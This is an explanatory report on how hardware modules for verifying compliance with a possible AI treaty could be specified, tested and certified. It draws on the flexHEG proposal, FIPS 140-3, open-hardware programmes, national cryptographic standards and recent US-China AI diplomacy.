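# Certifying AI Treaty Verification Modules from Independent Suppliers: Standards, Test Laboratories and Mutual Recognition

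## What a verification module is and what it means to certify one

A verification module is a small hardware device that observes an AI chip, a server or a network link and produces evidence about how it is used. Researchers have proposed such devices for checking compliance with an agreement between states to limit or monitor the development of advanced AI, though no such agreement exists yet. The prover is the party whose data centre is checked, and the verifier is the party that wants assurance about it. If two AI powers signed a treaty, each would be both prover and verifier, because each runs data centres and worries about the other's.

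The case for checking hardware is that training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, which very few companies design. Inspectors could in principle visit a data centre and read the code and logs, but they would learn commercial and military secrets, and few states would give a rival that access. A verification module would carry out the inspection on site and release only a conclusion.

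Chip makers are the companies best placed to build verification modules. If other firms are to supply them too, somebody must establish that each product meets a common specification, and rival states must believe the finding. In ordinary trade, certification serves this purpose. No treaty calls for verification modules, and they have no certification scheme. The closest existing schemes certify smart cards and cryptographic hardware.

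### The flexHEG proposal

ARIA, a British public agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned a three-part study of one such design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) present the device as a substitute for a neutral inspector, because they think it extremely difficult to find an institution that every major power would trust with the job.

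The device has two main parts. The guarantee processor is an auditable processor that monitors an AI chip and checks compliance with agreed rules. Ideally it sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. The secure enclosure surrounds both the chip and the guarantee processor, and it reveals tampering or reacts to it.

Suppose a state has promised to train no model with more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs. The processors then exchange authenticated messages, add up their counts across the cluster, and sign a statement that the total is within the limit, using a private key that never leaves the enclosure. The verifier checks the signature and learns that the prover kept to the limit, but not the exact total or anything about the model's design.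 If someone breaks into the enclosure, its sensors cause the key to be erased, and the device can no longer sign statements.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on whether it protects checks on past use or a promise about future use. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checks on past use, since a prover could not open large numbers of devices unnoticed. A promise about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules.

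Where the parts are installed matters a great deal to outside suppliers. A chip maker can integrate them into the accelerator's circuit board or into the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne rate this option best for security and access to data, because an attacker would struggle to alter signals that stay inside a chip. It is also the slowest option. They roughly guess that getting the change into all leading designs would take one to four years. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure from the research institute Epoch AI, for older chips to stop being useful in frontier work, which brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. A chip maker that started at the end of 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034, whereas the proposal aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027.

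The alternative is to retrofit existing accelerators with a part made by another firm. The part could be a card in a spare expansion slot, or a replacement for the module that manages the server. Petrie and Aarne see most promise in the network interface controller, which carries traffic between an accelerator and the wider cluster. Data-centre operators can already swap it for another manufacturer's, as Amazon is doing in its racks of Nvidia chips. A module in that position can treat the accelerator as a black box, so its maker needs to know less about the chip's internal design. Petrie and Aarne think third parties may be able to build one.

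An attacker can separate a retrofitted module from the chip more easily than a built-in one, and a prover might divert some chips before they are fitted with modules. A plug-in card that reads the accelerator's memory through other components may receive forged data. A retrofitted module's coverage also depends on its position on the network. An Nvidia H100 chip exchanges up to 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over its fastest links, compared with 128 gigabytes a second on the route to the broader network. A module on the slower route is easier to build, but it misses much of the traffic unless it can also read the chip's memory.

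An outside firm still needs some cooperation from the chip maker. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts a customer's work, blocked third-party devices from reading memory directly. An independent module that relied on reading memory this way would have needed Nvidia to change its product.

### Why either side may distrust the maker

The module sits in the prover's data centre, next to its most valuable secrets, so the prover will ask whether the device also sends those secrets to somebody else. The prover also has to worry about sabotage, because some versions of flexHEG can stop a chip from running without a valid licence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that one bloc might exploit a deliberate flaw in that licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips.

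The verifier fears false reports. A maker under the prover's influence could build modules that undercount, or keep copies of the signing keys so that the prover can forge statements. Aarne and Petrie list a compromised manufacturing process among the ways to defeat the whole system, along with later secret tampering and the diversion of devices to a hidden data centre.

The prover and the verifier would each be alarmed by a supplier based in the other's country. A firm in a third country might suit both better, though each would presumably wonder whether the other's intelligence service had interfered there. Aarne and Petrie recall similar speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which were published and could be read by outside experts.

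They also see commercial products as a doubtful starting point for the more ordinary reason that chip companies rush to market and compromise on security testing, and few of their customers are equipped to judge the result. They prefer an open-source design, or a new one that the rival states develop together, justifying each choice. Where trust is too low even for that, they suggest duplicate processors from each bloc that check each other. Even with a good design, a particular company's product may not follow it, and the purpose of certification is to check whether it does.

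### The chain behind a certificate

The landlord who buys a smoke alarm and the tenant whose life may depend on it both trust it, though neither can tell by looking whether it would detect a fire.

Certification begins with a specification. The European standard for smoke alarms, EN 14604, contains measurable requirements, such as a sound of at least 85 decibels at three metres. A supplier designs an alarm to meet them and sends samples to a test laboratory, where staff light small fires under controlled conditions and record when the alarm goes off. A certification body reviews the laboratory's report, inspects the factory and decides whether to issue a certificate. Its inspectors return from time to time to check that the factory still makes the same product.

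An accreditation body assesses whether the laboratory and the certification body are competent to do their work. It does not test smoke alarms itself. It assesses laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers staff, equipment, calibration, test methods and impartiality. It assesses organisations that certify products against ISO/IEC 17065. Under that standard, a certification body may not design or make the products it certifies, and whoever makes the final decision must not have carried out the evaluation.

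The last step is recognition by another state. When the supplier wants to sell abroad, the authorities there may accept the existing test results or certificate, or they may insist on repeating the whole process. They accept existing documents more readily if they trust the accreditation behind them. This acceptance is called mutual recognition, and it saves the supplier from paying for the same fire tests twice.

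Two features of the chain matter for a treaty. First, laboratories test samples, and a report under ISO/IEC 17025 must state that its results relate only to the items tested. Linking those samples to the thousands of units in a data centre requires factory inspection or further checks of installed devices. Second, the chain developed to catch carelessness and cost-cutting. The supplier usually pays the laboratory, and in the European Union each member state appoints a single national accreditation body. These arrangements cause little concern for products such as smoke alarms, but a state that suspects its rival of corrupting the laboratory, the accreditation body or both will want more assurance.

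Parts of a certification chain for verification modules already exist. Petrie and Aarne suggest in passing that a process like the one for FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, could be used for the guarantee processor. Laboratories accredited for that work have many of the relevant skills. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would have to standardise the design and set up oversight of production. Rival states have not yet agreed on a specification or arranged to recognise each other's certification. China does not belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which member states accept one another's security certificates.

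### Three claims that a certificate might make

A certification body that calls a module "certified" could be making any of three different claims, and treating them as one would cause much confusion about verification hardware.

**Conformance** means that the module meets every testable requirement in its specification. For example, a laboratory can run a computation of known size on an accelerator, compare the module's count with the true figure, and repeat the test with other workloads. Several of the 25 design goals that Petrie and Aarne set for flexHEG are also testable, including accurate timekeeping, access to workload data and compatibility with standard racks. If the specification is precise, two competent laboratories should reach the same result.

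**Attack resistance** means that the module withstands an attacker with stated skills, equipment and time. The laboratory tests this by attacking the module, so its finding depends on its people and its budget. A pass means that this team, with these tools, did not get in. The level of attacker matters a great deal because the adversary in a treaty is a government. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation-state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, though they find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to break. That cost matters because a prover who wants to cheat on a large scale may need to defeat thousands of modules. A verifier could therefore tolerate an attack that takes weeks of laboratory work on every unit, but not a network attack that compromises all of them at once.

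**Absence of hidden functions.** The module contains no behaviour that somebody deliberately built in and left out of the specification. Petrie and Aarne list this separately from attack resistance, with separate goals for the absence of surveillance or control backdoors and the absence of intentional security flaws. Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find hidden functions. Suppose a designer has added a circuit that activates only when a message contains a particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a laboratory testing a billion every second would need roughly 10²² years to try them all. Evidence for this claim therefore has to come from other methods, such as studying the design and physically comparing finished chips with it.

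A module can satisfy one claim and fail another. It might count perfectly but be compromised by the first competent attacker. It might also count perfectly and resist every outsider, but let the one party that knows the secret number obtain its keys.

The prover and the verifier have different priorities among these claims. Attack resistance mainly protects the verifier, because the prover keeps the module in its own building and has time to attack it. The prover cares more about hidden functions that leak data or shut chips down, while the verifier also fears hidden functions that falsify reports. Conformance matters to both, if only because false alarms would waste the prover's computing time and frustrate the verifier. A certificate that covered only conformance would be the easiest to obtain, but it would not address either side's worst fears.

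### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, have only begun to talk. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that after President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to the White House, President Xi's state visit to Washington in September led to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

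Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives China's account, which matches the American one except that it keeps the term "artificial intelligence", where the White House adopted Trump's preferred "super intelligence". Diplomats can use two terms for the same thing, but a technical specification would need a single, defined term.

Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Two days before the meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

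AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. They disagreed on regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue in November. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

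The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other of incidents and, by Bessent's account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. This is not a verification treaty, because they have announced no limit on AI development and no way for either to check the other's data centres. An incident channel depends on each side's willingness to report on itself, which a verification module would make unnecessary.

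The dispute over chips also affects who could supply modules. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had ordered few as the country tried to build its own chips. Modules for a US–China agreement would therefore have to work with both Chinese and American accelerators, and a design that only Nvidia could build into its chips would cover only part of the hardware.

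## Turning an open specification into tests that a laboratory can run

FlexHEG's design goals include "accurate timekeeping" because some promises to limit AI development would depend on dates. A laboratory cannot yet certify that a device meets this goal, because nobody has said how accurate the clock must be. One laboratory might accept a clock that drifts by a minute a month, and another might reject it.

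Someone first has to turn a goal in the specification into a requirement with a test and a pass mark. For example, the module's clock might have to stay within one second of true time over a month, at any temperature from 10 to 60 °C, even if the module loses mains power for three days. The laboratory puts the module in a climate chamber for 30 days, cuts the power for three of those days, and compares its clock with a reference clock. The module passes if the two never differ by more than a second. Two competent laboratories should then reach the same verdict, and a supplier can run the test itself before paying for certification.

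The pass mark is often a political choice. Petrie and Aarne want modules to add little to the cost of a data centre. As a rough guess, they would tolerate an increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with high-level political support. A module that added 4% would exceed the first limit but meet the second. Laboratory staff have no basis for choosing between these limits, so the parties to the agreement would have to.

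Network equipment is an example of how much detail this takes. The ND iTC (2025), a technical community of companies, government agencies, laboratories and academics, publishes the tests that accompany a protection profile, the Common Criteria document that sets security requirements for a class of products. For each requirement, evaluators may have to check the product's technical description and manual, and run tests. A product that fails any of these checks fails the evaluation, and evaluators can skip or change a check only if the certification body agrees.

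One requirement is that a device must log security events. To test this, evaluators trigger every event on a list and compare each log entry with the format in the manual. If the device rejects another machine's digital certificate, the log entry must include the reason, such as that the certificate has expired. An entry that says only "something is wrong with the certificate" fails.

The community released its document less than six months after publishing the first public draft in September 2014. But it could build on an earlier American profile, and no such profile exists for verification modules.

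### Sorting the 25 design goals

Petrie and Aarne group their 25 goals by purpose. The table below instead sorts them by what a laboratory could do with them, as inferred from the work test laboratories already do.

| What a laboratory could do | Design goals |
|---|---|
| Test now, given a pass mark (14) | General-purpose logic; access to workload data; accurate timekeeping; control of accelerator use; protection against non-invasive attacks; confidential and authenticated communication; confidential storage; secure updates; low power consumption; compatibility with cooling; compatibility with racks and interconnects; little effect on interconnect speed; hardware reliability; compatibility with different accelerators |
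| Test after somebody develops a method (6) | Automated checking of guarantees; resistance to invasive attacks; verification of the system's integrity by third parties; infrequent false positives; simple demonstration of compliance; little effect on developers' work |
| Not settle with any conformance test (2) | No surveillance or control backdoors; no intentional security flaws |
| Leave to buyers and planners (3) | Low additional cost; readiness for large-scale deployment by 2027; integration at short notice |

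Even the goals in the first row need careful drafting. For confidential communication, Petrie and Aarne discuss AES-GCM, a common encryption method that needs a new number, or nonce, for each message. A single repeat under the same key can let an attacker work out that key. A power failure is a likely cause of repeats, because a badly designed module may lose its count and start again. A laboratory could cut the power 10,000 times at random moments, record every nonce, and fail the module at the first repeat.

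Resistance to invasive attacks is harder to test. Laboratories already attack the casings of small cryptographic devices, but Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating. An AI chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid may have to pass through the wall of its enclosure, which gives an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, lists the privacy of chip owners and protection against state-level physical attackers among the open problems.

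Testing for false positives is difficult because the laboratory has to choose which permitted workloads to run. A module might never raise a false alarm during ordinary training but still flag an unusual research project that is permitted. The parties would need to agree on a collection of permitted workloads, keep some of them secret so that suppliers could not tune their products to the test, and replace workloads as AI methods changed. The collection would also have to be large, because a laboratory would have to run about 3,000 permitted workloads without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a module wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000.

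A conformance test cannot show whether a module meets the two goals about backdoors and intentional flaws, because it compares the module with its specification, which would not describe a backdoor.

### An illustration: hashing the traffic on a network link

The specification that follows is the author's illustration, not a published proposal, and the figures in it are examples.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single bit changes the value, and with a good hash function nobody can find two sets of data that have the same value. The module in this example watches an optical cable between two groups of accelerators. The cable carries up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second in each direction, the speed of the fastest network controllers that Petrie and Aarne describe. A splitter gives the module a copy of the light. Once a second,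 the module sends the verifier a signed hash of the traffic in each direction.

The hash keeps the traffic secret but prevents the prover from changing the record later. The prover briefly keeps its own recording of everything on the cable. After receiving the hashes, the verifier picks a few seconds at random, and the prover must save the recordings of those seconds for inspectors to examine inside the data centre. If a recording produces the same hash, it is genuine, and the inspectors can check whether it fits the work the prover declared.

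The instruction "hash the traffic" is too vague to serve as a specification. Two honest suppliers might differ on whether to include the address information at the front of each packet, or on how to treat repeated packets. Their modules would then report different values for the same traffic, and the verifier would suspect cheating. A single hashing circuit also could not keep up with the cable's data rate, so the module must divide the data among many circuits, and every supplier must divide it in the same way.

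In this example, the module takes everything on the cable in order of arrival, cuts it into one-megabyte blocks, hashes each block with the American algorithm SHA-384, and then hashes the list of those hashes. A full second of traffic produces 100,000 block hashes and one final 48-byte hash.

| Requirement | Supplier's evidence | Laboratory's test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct hashes:** the module reports the right value for each direction every second | Hashing design and source code | Send known traffic for 24 hours, from an idle link to full speed, with damaged and repeated packets; compare the results with a reference program | All 172,800 values match |
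| **No other output:** the module sends only its signed reports | Circuit diagrams; a list of all connectors and message formats | Record everything the module sends during those 24 hours; look for radio signals in a shielded room | Every byte matches the reference program's output; reports leave within a millisecond of schedule; no radio signal exceeds the agreed limit |
| **Key storage:** the signing key never leaves the module | A description of how the module creates, stores and uses the key | Try to read the key through every command and connector; measure power use during a million signatures | No attempt returns the key; the leakage score stays below 4.5 |
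| **Tamper evidence:** opening the module leaves traces | Drawings of the enclosure; 40 sample modules | Give specialists four weeks to open and reclose 20 modules; ask inspectors to pick them out from all 40 | Inspectors find all 20 and wrongly accuse at most one other |
| **Signed updates:** the module accepts new software only if both states have signed it | Update design and signing procedure | Offer 1,000 updates with a missing signature, an altered bit or an old version number; offer valid updates and cut the power midway | The module rejects all 1,000, installs the valid updates and restarts after every power cut |

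The test for other output works only if the laboratory can predict every byte. Many signature methods use a new random number each time, and a module designed to leak data could hide it in those numbers. The specification should therefore require a signature method that doesn't use random numbers. The laboratory can then load the same test key into the module and the reference program and check that their reports are identical. A module that passed would have sent nothing extra during those 24 hours, but it could still contain a function that runs only after a secret trigger.

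The leakage score in the third row comes from a standard statistical test that compares the module's power use when it signs with one fixed key and when it signs with random keys. A consistent difference suggests that an attacker could learn about the key by measuring power. The score is the difference between the two averages divided by the random variation expected in that difference. In a single comparison, chance alone would produce a score beyond 4.5 only about once in 150,000 times. A laboratory with better instruments or ten million signatures might find a leak that the first laboratory missed.

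If inspectors find all 20 opened modules in the tamper test, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that they would detect at least 86% of modules opened in the same way. That detection rate could be enough for a treaty. Suppose a prover opened 100 of the 1,000 modules in a data centre, and inspectors examined 50 at random. At 86%, they would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one. This calculation assumes that the prover has no better method of opening modules than the laboratory's specialists, which is optimistic when the prover is a government.

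### How open hardware projects handle the same step

Three existing projects also have to decide whether a product matches an open design or meets a public security standard. Two of them, OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its identity keys and checks software before it runs.

OpenTitan uses its trademark to control conformance. Anyone may build a chip from the design, but OpenTitan's *Trademark Usage Policy* allows a supplier to call the product "an OpenTitan chip" only if the project has approved that particular implementation. Without approval, the supplier must describe it as unofficial. The project therefore both writes the design and judges products based on it. It is unclear whether the project publishes the findings behind an approval.

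Caliptra is a block of circuitry and software that manufacturers can build into data-centre processors, including AI chips. Anyone can integrate the block, but a committee of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decides who may use the trademark, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-hardware organisation that hosts the code. To use it, a manufacturer must first complete a trademark audit, which many combine with an independent security review, according to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. For a treaty module, this arrangement would let Nvidia help judge its own competitors, and China would be unlikely to leave the decision to four American companies.

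That independent review usually takes place under SAFE, a programme that the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, launched in 2023. A device maker hires a reviewer from an approved list. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the point of view of one such reviewer, NCC Group. The maker hands over design documents and source code. The reviewer works out who might attack the device and how, then looks for vulnerabilities in individual components. More demanding reviews also cover how components interact and how well the device resists physical attack. The maker fixes what it can, and the reviewer tests the device again.

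The maker receives a detailed report. A shorter report is intended for the public, and IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments* describes it as a signed file that identifies the exact firmware version and gives a severity score for each finding. The maker can withhold this report if the results are embarrassing, but then cannot claim SAFE endorsement. Under a treaty, the laboratory would need to send its findings to both states at the same time, whatever the supplier wanted.

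Caliptra's developers were more open than SAFE requires. Both the full and short reports of NCC Group's 2023 firmware review are public. NCC Group (2023) examined questions similar to those for a verification module, such as whether an attacker could bypass the checks on new firmware or silently drop a measurement from the record. The review covered the shared code, so each manufacturer that builds Caliptra into a chip still has to show that it did so correctly.

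SAFE reviews have no pass or fail result. A review shows that competent people looked at the device and lists what they found. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a set of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. to give reviewers something to check against. Some are easy to test, such as the one in *Requirements* (Hummel, 2026) that a device refuse to install an older version of its firmware over a newer one. But a server must also be "reasonably difficult" to attack from its front panel, which Hummel explains as needing special equipment and considerable time, and two laboratories could easily disagree about whether a server meets that requirement.

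The vagueness is partly deliberate. Hummel wants suppliers to follow the spirit of the requirements, and a product may have known vulnerabilities if the buyer finds them acceptable. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer explains whether it is still secure, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*. This discretion suits a cloud company, which knows how it will use the device and will bear the loss if it judges badly. Two rival states would argue over such exceptions, so they would need firmer pass criteria than the industry uses.

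### Two countries' lists of algorithms

A specification must also name the cryptographic algorithms that a module uses, and the United States and China approve different ones. American government rules call for algorithms such as AES for encryption and the SHA family for hashing. China has its own set, with SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Chinese laboratories look for these algorithms when they test a cryptographic module against GM/T 0028, China's standard for such products. A module that supported only one country's set would have trouble getting approved in the other.

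Industry rules that look neutral can still favour one side. S.O.L.I.D. accepts algorithms that any national standards body has approved. But Hummel adds that public-key algorithms, the type used for signatures, must meet CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency (NSA) list for national security systems. Of the three Chinese algorithms, SM3 and SM4 could therefore qualify, but SM2 could not because it is a public-key algorithm outside that list.

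The Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, shows how one specification can serve both countries. A TPM is a security chip, found in most modern PCs, that stores keys and records which software the machine started. Version 1.2 of its specification relied on particular Western algorithms, and China developed a separate chip with its own. TPM 2.0 gives each algorithm an identification number. The American hash SHA-256 is number 11, and the Chinese hash SM3 is number 18. Software uses the same command for both and changes only the number. One chip can support AES and SHA alongside SM2, SM3 and SM4, and it can keep parallel records of the same software under an American and a Chinese hash.

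The TPM 2.0 specification allows many algorithms but does not require every chip to support them all, so two conforming chips may have too few in common to work together. A treaty specification would have to make both national sets of algorithms compulsory. Laboratories would then test each algorithm as well as the commands common to both sets.

The link-hashing module could compute both a SHA-384 and an SM3 hash of the traffic and sign its report with both an American and a Chinese algorithm. If the verifier required both hashes to match and both signatures to be valid, a prover would have to defeat both sets of algorithms to forge a report. The second hash would not make the prover's secrets any safer, because a weakness in either function might reveal something about the traffic. The module would also have to do roughly twice as much hashing to keep up with the cable.

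### Why the algorithms must be replaceable

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

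The weaknesses have always been in the mathematics. The day before they became known, a laboratory could have tested an affected product, found every answer correct and recommended a certificate. Its tests would have shown that the product carried out the algorithm properly, but not that the algorithm was sound.

Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had warned that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust and firmware signatures may be difficult to change during a device's life. Buyers who choose badly may have to replace the hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory treated the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than its strength. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. SM2 would not qualify, because a large quantum computer could break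 it. China has begun its own search for successors.

Moving to the new standards once would not be enough. Anthropic had also found a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main American post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that against these standards the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far from practical. The group still expects improvements soon. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace any scheme quickly.

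Much of the work of making a verification module's cryptography replaceable has to happen before manufacture. The first code that runs when a device starts is usually fixed in the chip, and it checks the signature on everything that follows. If its only signature algorithm fails, no update can repair it. A safer module would have two permanent signature checks based on different mathematics and require both to succeed. It would also need reprogrammable hashing circuits or a spare set. The report format would need room for longer signatures, because a signature from the strongest version of ML-DSA is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common older type. A laboratory could test all this by installing a replacement algorithm and repeating the 24-hour traffic test.

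The December announcement would also have caused trouble between treaty partners, because the two companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. If Chinese inspectors had been relying on modules that used an affected algorithm, the US government would have known about the weakness first, and the Chinese government would still not know which algorithm to replace. If the modules had added a second signature using an algorithm from the Chinese set, a forger who could exploit the American algorithm would still have had to break the Chinese one.

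The states must also agree on who can approve replacing an algorithm in a working module. Requiring both to approve every update would let either block an urgent repair, but letting one act alone would let it change what the module does. The states could partly avoid this problem by having laboratories test a reserve signature algorithm in advance and including it, switched off, in every module. Either state could then order the modules to add the reserve signature to their reports, but removing an existing signature would require the consent of both.

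## How FIPS 140-3 validation works

A FIPS 140-3 certificate means that an accredited laboratory has tested a cryptographic module and that the American and Canadian governments have accepted the laboratory's report. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. It can be as small as a software library on a phone. The closest product to a guarantee processor is probably the hardware security module (HSM), a hardened card or box in which banks and cloud companies keep their most valuable keys.

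The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together. Before they announced it in 1995, suppliers of encryption products had to satisfy each government office separately. US federal agencies must now use validated modules to encrypt sensitive unclassified data. NIST treats data encrypted with anything else as unencrypted.

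Petrie and Aarne thought a similar process could work for the guarantee processor. To see what that would involve, suppose a small company has built the link-hashing module from the previous section and wants a certificate for it.

### From contract to certificate

The company first draws a cryptographic boundary around the parts of the module that the certificate will cover, which might be the whole device or a single chip. It then hires a laboratory and hands over design documents and source code. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) bars a laboratory from testing a module it helped to design or build, or has a stake in. The company can ship the module to the laboratory or host the testers at its own premises.

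Laboratory staff check the algorithms by giving the module test inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. The module's source of random numbers needs a separate validation, because predictable random numbers lead to predictable keys. The staff also check the whole module against the standard's requirements. When they find a fault, the company corrects it and they test again. The laboratory reports to the two governments only once it concludes that the module conforms. If a treaty used this process, a rival state would not learn how many attempts a supplier had needed or what had gone wrong in them.

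Government reviewers work from the laboratory's report and do not repeat the tests. After a quick check for obvious defects, they send the laboratory written comments, and the exchange continues until the reviewers have no more questions. If the laboratory takes more than 90 days to answer, the review goes on hold. After 180 days, the programme normally drops the module. It may also drop a module whose review has lasted two years, and the company then has to start again and pay again.

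A module that passes receives a certificate number and an entry on NIST's website. The entry gives the exact version the laboratory tested and links to a public description of what the module does and how to operate it securely. Once a month, both governments sign a list of the new certificates. Buyers have to check for themselves that the version they receive is the one on the website.

The United States and Canada normally decide together whether to validate a module. But if export-control law prevents a test report from leaving the United States, NIST reviews it alone, and the public entry omits the names of the product and its maker. A treaty could hardly allow this exception, because it would let one party certify modules without the other seeing the test reports.

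### Changes and expiry

A normal certificate lasts five years. As a temporary way to shorten the queue, NIST also issues interim certificates, which last two years and rely more heavily on the laboratory's judgement. Older accelerators will probably stop being useful in frontier work within five years, so one normal certificate could cover a verification module's working life if nobody changed the module.

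When a supplier updates a module, the new version is not validated until it has gone through the programme. The amount of retesting depends on the change. If a bug fix does not affect security, a laboratory can check it with a few tests. If less than 30% of the security features change, the supplier can apply for an update to the validation. A module with larger changes counts as a new module. If a flaw needed urgent repair, a data centre would have to choose between the validated module with the flaw and a repaired version that had not been validated. The parties to a treaty would need to agree beforehand which to run.

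A certificate can also lose its active status without any change to the module. NIST moves a certificate to a "historical" list when it expires, when NIST withdraws approval for one of the module's algorithms, or when another validated module inside the certified one becomes historical. Agencies may keep using a historical module if they judge the risk acceptable. Revocation is more serious and follows discoveries such as a security flaw or false information in the application. If NIST withdrew approval for an algorithm because of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026, every certificate that relied on it could become historical at the same time.

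The largest recent change of this kind came on 21 September 2026, when all remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, became historical. NIST had published the date years in advance, and the change did not require anyone to find a flaw in the devices. They still work, but the change affects sales because NIST advises that agencies "should not include" historical modules in new purchases, as Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*.

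An expiry date would cause more trouble between rival states. Once a module's certificate expired, the prover might argue that it no longer had to run the module, or the verifier might reject the module's reports even though the module had not changed. The two states would have to agree on the status of installed modules before the first certificate expired.

### The ISO standards underneath

FIPS 140-3 contains few technical requirements of its own. As NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains, it refers to two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790 sets requirements in 11 areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests. ISO/IEC 24759 specifies how laboratories test modules against those requirements. NIST wrote in the Federal Register (2019) that it adopted the two standards because companies now build, sell and use commercial cryptography worldwide.

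For each requirement, ISO/IEC 24759 gives a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the supplier must provide, and the work the tester must do. For example, one requirement is that a casing be opaque. In simplified form, the statement is that nobody can see the circuitry from outside. The supplier describes the casing material, and the tester shines a strong light at the casing and looks through any gaps. The table for the link-hashing module in the previous section has much the same layout, so a treaty specification could add its own requirements in a form that laboratories already use.

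The ISO standards also allow the body that runs a validation programme to add or remove tests and replace whole annexes. NIST, for example, has substituted its own lists of approved algorithms, while China's GM/T 0028 draws on the same ISO standard but serves a programme with Chinese algorithms. A treaty body could probably do the same, keeping the common requirements and writing an annex that made both national sets of algorithms compulsory. This would be much quicker than negotiating a security standard from scratch.

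However, it would have to specify an edition. ISO published new editions of both standards in 2025, as atsec's *The Publication of ISO/IEC 19790:2025 and ISO/IEC 24759:2025* reports. FIPS 140-3 adopted the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 24759, and NIST's page on the standards still referred to those in January 2026.

### The four security levels

ISO/IEC 19790 defines four security levels, each adding requirements to the one below. A module receives a level in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these. One Apple module on NIST's list carries the label "SL2/PHY3", meaning Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security. A treaty could similarly require a very strong casing without requiring the highest level in every other area.

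| Level | Physical requirements for hardware | What happens if someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with an ordinary protective coating | Possibly nothing |
| 2 | An opaque casing with tamper-evident coating or seals, or locks that resist picking | The intruder leaves visible damage |
| 3 | A strong casing or hard coating; sensors on removable covers and doors; vents that block probes; protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, or tests of how the module behaves in them | Opening a cover erases the keys, but drilling through a wall may not |
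| 4 | Sensors around the whole module; automatic reaction to abnormal temperature or voltage; protection against deliberately induced faults | Breaking through any side erases the keys |

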